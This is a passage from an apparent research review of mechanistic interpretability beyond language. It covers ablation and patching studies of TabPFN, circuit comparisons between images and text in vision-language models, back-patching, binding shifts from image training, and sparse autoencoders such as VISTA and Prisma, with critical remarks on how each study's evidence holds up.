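In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched TabPFN 2.5 for the attention heads responsible for a prediction. Each of the model's 18 layers has three heads that exchange information between columns. They switched off one head at a time on two artificial tasks, the formula a·b + c and the squared sum of 50 columns. The table gives the largest change in the prediction for each head, in standard deviations.

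| Head | a·b + c | Squared sum of 50 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2 had the largest effect on both tasks. The researchers emphasise that its most important layer moved from 0 to 16, possibly because the second task is harder. But on the second task, the head still had an effect of 0.066 at layer 0, slightly below its maximum. It therefore kept its early effect and gained another near the end of the network, which is a smaller change than a shift from one to the other.

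When they patched all of a layer's activations from an uncorrupted run into a corrupted one, the correct prediction returned almost completely at every layer. They interpret this as a sign of a highly distributed representation, but the result is uninformative because any network would behave this way, for the reason already given for sequential VAE encoders.

The researchers tried steering by computing a direction from some rows and adding it to the activations for others, but this hardly improved the predictions at any place they tried. They suggest that TabPFN represents a task through how its attention relates the rows to each other, which would leave no fixed direction to add. Sharma and colleagues found a shared encoding of frequency, which shows that some fixed directions do exist, so the failure may be limited to this task or to this way of finding a direction.

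Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied whole layers in six tabular models, including three versions of TabPFN, on 49 classification datasets. Skipping an early layer usually hurt performance most, while skipping a middle or late one often had little effect. They also trained a separate output stage for every layer to follow the prediction as it formed. When they skipped a middle layer, predictions got worse at first and then recovered in the following layers.

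This recovery is known as self-repair. If later layers compensate for a head that has been switched off, the head looks less important than it is. This may partly explain the small effects in the table above.

Balef and colleagues tested how much the layers repeat each other's work by training a small model that applies one layer up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, with 20% of the parameters. Applying the layer once gave much worse results, so the model needed the repetition but could mostly do without differences between layers. Language models also have redundant middle layers, but they tolerate swapped layers better and depend more on their last layer. There is no equivalent experiment on image generators, though one would be easy to run on a diffusion transformer.

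### Results by kind of claim

Claims about methods have done best outside images, and claims about rankings and components have done worst.

| Kind of claim | Held outside images | Failed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Sparse autoencoders on text, music and proteins; layer localisation in music; steering in time series | Moving one latent dimension in a text VAE; steering TabPFN |
| Property | A few layers control many concepts in music; content forms in stages in text; disentanglement scores vary with the seed | A standard VAE usually keeps some latent dimensions, but on text it collapsed |
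| Ranking | No clear case | The best text VAE on one set of sentences did poorly on the other |
| Component | No clear case | Layer positions and the timing of content differ between models of the same modality |

The methods that carried over, sparse autoencoders and patching, both work on a network's internal activations, which are continuous numbers whatever the input is. Researchers had to adapt the steps that connect those activations to the data, such as choosing which masked positions to use or how long a sound clip must be. Changing a latent dimension of a VAE depends more on the data, because it requires a latent space without gaps, which the image models had and the text model lacked.

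None of these experiments tests the main findings of the image VAE research, such as the trade-off between causal effects and disentanglement. The text VAE study has the known factors needed for such a test, but it did not measure causal effects. Its sentences and code are public, so someone could add this measurement, preferably using a decoder that outputs all words at once to avoid the collapse.

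The published record is also likely to be too favourable, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 20 groups try an image method on new data and it works for ten. If 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures are published, readers see eight successes and two failures, and a method that works half the time appears to work 80% of the time. Published failures often come with a remedy, as with the restaurant reviews, where the β-VAE's failure is the motivation for a better model. A group that found uninterpretable features in a model of bank records and had no remedy may never have published the result.

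## Comparing images and text inside one model

A vision-language model answers questions about both pictures and text, so a researcher can compare the two in one model by giving it a picture and then a written description of the same scene. The same weights process both, so any difference in the circuits must come from the input.

### What a shared model can and cannot test

An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes patches and words as one sequence of tokens and writes its answer as text.

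The comparison still has confounds. Images pass through an encoder that text does not, they take up more tokens, and many models are trained on text long before they are trained on images. The encoder can also lose information. In the talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman reports that the encoders in such models represent geometrically different objects in much the same way, and that the models almost always fail to count the sides of abstract shapes. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) removes one confound by freezing both the encoder and the language model and training only a linear adapter between them, so that learning to use images cannot change how the language model processes text.

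A more serious limitation is that these models usually take images as input but produce only text. Studying them can show whether a model counts objects in a picture as it counts words in a list, but not whether the layers that control style in an image generator have a counterpart in a text generator. As with TabPFN, studying them also does not test the findings about VAEs.

### Five tasks in two versions

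The most detailed comparison is by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They prepared five tasks, each as a picture and as text:

- Counting: how many objects of one kind appear among several, shown in a picture or listed as words.
- Arithmetic: the result of a calculation such as 56 + 14, typed or shown as a picture of the written calculation.
- Ordering: the colour of, for example, the third of four objects from the left.
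- Factual recall: the sport an athlete plays, the instrument a musician plays or the country a landmark is in, given a name or a photograph.
- Sentiment: whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate each of the three models was on text than on pictures. A negative number means the model was more accurate on pictures.

| Task | Qwen2-7B-VL | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
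|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Ordering | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

The models did better on text in 13 of the 15 cases. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know whether different circuits cause this gap.

### How the researchers found the circuits

The researchers treated each attention head or neuron, at one position in the prompt, as a component. To find the important ones, they paired every prompt with another that has a different answer, and measured the logit difference (LD), which is how much more strongly the model favours the correct answer than the other one. Activation patching would show each component's effect on LD, but there are too many components to patch one at a time. The researchers instead estimated each effect by multiplying the difference in the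 component's activation between the two prompts by the average rate at which LD changes with that activation. If the activation differs by 3 and LD changes by 0.1 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.3.

They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked components that could do the task almost alone, as measured by its faithfulness:

F = (LD of the circuit − LD of no circuit) / (LD of the full model − LD of no circuit)

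Nikankin and colleagues measured a circuit's logit difference (LD) by replacing the activation of every component outside the circuit with its activation from the other prompt. For the "no circuit" baseline, they replaced the activations of all components. Faithfulness is the circuit's LD minus the baseline LD, divided by the full model's LD minus the baseline LD. If the full model has an LD of 5, the baseline −5 and the circuit 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 8/10, or 0.8. They accepted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8.

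### How far the circuits overlap

Each circuit has one part at the positions of the data (the picture or the list), another at the positions of the query, such as "How many bananas are there?", and a third at the final token, where the model generates its answer. The researchers measured the overlap between the picture circuit and the text circuit by dividing the number of components in both by the number in at least one. They then rescaled the result so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0.

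The overlap averaged only 18%. It was close to zero for the data, 12% for the query and 38% for the answer. The 12% for the query is the most surprising figure because its words are nearly identical in both versions.

However, the score cannot reach 100% when the circuits differ in size. For counting in Gemma-3-12B, the text circuit contains 5% of the model's components and the picture circuit contains 20%. Even if the whole text circuit were inside the picture circuit, the overlap would be 5/20, which becomes about 22% after rescaling. The text circuit is less than half the size of the picture circuit in 11 of the 15 cases. Much of the difference is probably in the data positions, since pictures have more tokens, but Nikankin and colleagues do not give separate sizes for the three parts.

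A comparison within one modality would also help interpret the 18% overlap between text and pictures. If the circuits for counting words in a list and counting words in a sentence overlapped by only 30%, the 18% would be weak evidence that the circuits differ because of modality. Nikankin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found high overlap between similar tasks in language models, which suggests that 18% is low, but they did not measure this baseline in their own models.

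### Swapping parts between circuits

Two circuits can do the same job with different components. To test for this, the researchers replaced one part of the text circuit with the corresponding part of the picture circuit, and vice versa, then measured faithfulness again. They used a random set of components of the same size as the lower limit.

Swapping the query or answer parts had little effect, but on every task, swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. The model therefore seems to process the question and produce the answer in functionally similar ways for images and text, but to process the data differently.

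Nikankin and colleagues infer that the query and answer positions contain redundant components, with different sets performing similar functions. Another possible explanation is that the few shared components contribute most to performance, which the overlap score would miss because it counts all components equally. The swap would then succeed because it left the most important components in place. Removing the shared components from the swapped part and repeating the test would distinguish the two explanations.

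The failure of the data swap is easier to interpret, but its cause is still unknown. It may come from the content of the pictures or from the format in which the encoder outputs them. Repeating the swap on a model trained without a separate image encoder would help separate these causes.

### Moving image representations to earlier layers

The model's representations of pictures and text become more similar with depth. The comparison matched each image token with the most similar token in the text version at the same layer. The similarity became high only after the later positions had already collected much of their information from the picture.

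They therefore tried to make the text-like representations available at earlier layers, using a method called back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the image tokens' activations at a later layer, and ran it again with these activations in place of those at an earlier layer. For counting in Qwen2-7B-VL, moving activations from around layer 20 to around layer 15 worked best. Across all models and tasks, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

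These gains are probably too optimistic, because the researchers report the best combination of layers for each model and task. In a model with 40 layers, they search up to 1,197 combinations. Qwen2-7B-VL gained 2.1 points on sentiment, or about five of the 245 pictures, and the best of so many attempts could do that by luck. The average also depends heavily on Pixtral-12B's gain of 17.8 points on sentiment, which accounts for about a quarter of the total. The gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, are more convincing because the three models were tested on 3,000 questions.

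Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which could help by itself. As a control, the researchers applied it to the text prompts, where the gains were smaller than on images in about 79% of cases. But accuracy on text often had little room to rise. Qwen2-7B-VL, for example, already solved 99.2% of the typed calculations without the patch. Repeating the patch usually lowered accuracy. This is better evidence that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit, although Nikankin and colleagues attribute the decline to activations unlike any the model was trained on.

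### Training on images changes how a model reads text

When images and text share weights, learning from pictures can also change how a model processes text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed that some vision-language models find information in long texts better than the language models they were built from. To investigate, they trained a small 12-layer transformer on an artificial task. The context lists coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle". A second list assigns an item to each shape, and the model must name the item that belongs to a given colour. For "red", it has to find the circle and then the circle's item.

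The model learned the text version perfectly for contexts of up to eight objects but did badly on longer ones. The researchers then trained it on a version with pictures of the shapes, and finally on a mixture of 20% picture tasks and 80% text tasks, never with more than eight objects. They tested all models on text with up to 32 objects. Because pictures use many tokens, they also trained versions with meaningless tokens inserted between the objects, to check whether training on longer inputs explains the gain.

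| Training | Average accuracy on longer texts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Text only, with inserted tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Text, then images, then both | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| Text, then images, then both, with inserted tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 |

Training on images raised accuracy by 32.3 points, but the inserted tokens alone raised it by 20.3. Given the standard errors, this 12-point gap is somewhat uncertain. The 26.1-point difference between the two models that both had inserted tokens is stronger evidence. Longer inputs therefore explain part of the improvement but probably not all of it.

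Buzeta and colleagues attribute the rest to a change in binding, the way a model links an object to its properties. With positional binding, the model looks up "the second object", while with symbolic binding it looks for the object that matches "red", wherever that object is. To tell the two apart, the researchers took activations from a prompt in which the answer's position had changed and patched them into the original prompt. Suppose red is first in the original prompt and second in the changed one. If patching makes the model answer with the second object's item, the activations carried a position. If the model still gives the item for red, they carried the colour.

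In the final layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the model trained on images relied mainly on content, even after it had returned to text. The proposed reason is that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help find the answer. If this hypothesis is correct, the shift to content should disappear when every picture shows the objects in fixed places and in a fixed order, which would be a simple control. Accuracy can also rise a lot without this shift, as it did in the model with inserted tokens, which still relied mostly on position.

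The evidence from large models is mixed. The table compares three generations of the Qwen language model with their vision-language versions on a similar text task, in which the model must work out, for example, where the person who likes oranges lives.

| Generation | Accuracy, language model → vision-language model | Ratio of symbolic to positional binding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 30.6% → 30.8% | 1.38 → 1.50 |
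| Qwen 2.5 | 34.5% → 39.9% | 1.22 → 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 48.2% → 63.5% | 1.82 → 2.46 |

The ratio rises in all three models, and Qwen 3 has the largest increase in both columns. But the ratio rises more in Qwen 2 than in Qwen 2.5, even though accuracy hardly changes in Qwen 2. The released versions may also differ in more than their training on images. The small model is better evidence that the kind of training data can change a mechanism, and that a mechanism learned from pictures can persist in text. So a circuit found in a language model may no longer describe that model after it is trained on images.

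### Sparse features for pictures and for words

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct way to reuse knowledge of text, because researchers have already labelled many of the features in language models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces VISTA, a method that expresses image tokens in these labelled features. An autoencoder trained on text reconstructs an activation well only if the activation resembles those that text produces. VISTA adds this reconstruction error to the loss of the adapter that produces the image tokens, so the adapter learns to produce tokens that the text features can describe.

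With this change, the most active text features matched the contents of the image three times as often. The researchers also edited the features of single objects to remove or replace those objects in the model's perception of a scene. Removal improved by 35% and replacement by 47% over vision-only methods. These edits show that the text features affect how the model interprets the image.

VISTA shows that a model can learn to represent pictures with text features, but it does not show that ordinary models already do so. The threefold improvement suggests that the match is much poorer without the extra training. A dictionary built from text may also lack features for visual details that people rarely describe, such as a particular texture.

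Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for studying vision and video models, that effective autoencoders trained directly on vision models can be much less sparse than those trained on language models, with more features active at once. A sparsity setting that works for text may therefore be too strict for images. Sparsity also depends on the penalty λ, so a fair comparison needs autoencoders with similar reconstruction quality.

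They also found that replacing a vision model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss. Wang, Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect in diffusion language models, so it isn't limited to images. Vision transformers and diffusion language models both let each position use information from positions on either side, which could partly explain the effect.

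### Does each kind of data need its own research?

In a 2024 announcement of Prisma, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Sonia Joseph called it crucial to develop interpretability for data other than language. One commenter considered such work a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to calling it crucial, because mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared Joseph's claim to saying that fusion research must not focus on building plants in the United States because many countries will need them, when the hard part is building one that works anywhere. Researchers should check that other modalities pose no additional obstacles, the commenter argued, but there was little reason to expect a method to solve the problem for language and fail for images.

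Another commenter replied that image models might be the better place to start. They are much smaller than language models of comparable ability, and for an image autoencoder the researcher knows the ideal output, which is the input. Language also comes with ready-made concepts, so researchers may look only for features that already have names.

Joseph expects many techniques to carry over because vision and language transformers have similar architectures, but she lists differences that need separate attention. In a language model, each word can use information only from earlier words, while in a typical vision transformer information flows in all directions, which makes it harder to trace. Images also have no fixed vocabulary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". In a reply to the comments, Joseph suggested that language may be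 the special case, since people have already divided it into concepts they understand. In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, she asks how far research on circuits and sparse autoencoders is rediscovering earlier work on causal inference and disentanglement.

For methods, the evidence mostly supports the commenter who compared the field to fusion research. In a preliminary demonstration, Joseph used activation patching on a single attention head to switch a vision transformer's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". Nikankin and colleagues used the same procedure to find circuits for pictures and text, and Buzeta and colleagues applied a test of binding from language research to a model trained on images. Adapting a method can still be difficult. Patching requires a suitable second input, which is easy to make for text by changing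 one word in a sentence. For images it is harder, and Rudman attributes the slow progress on multimodal models to the lack of good ways to corrupt an image.

The evidence favours studying particular circuits separately for images and text. In all three models, the components that read a list of objects were not the ones that read a picture. The components that produce the answer are a safer choice for an intervention meant to work on both, although their overlap was only 38%.

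The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because the swapping experiment is the kind of check the commenter recommended. The swap worked for two parts of the circuit and failed for the third. To run the experiment, the researchers first had to find a separate circuit for pictures.
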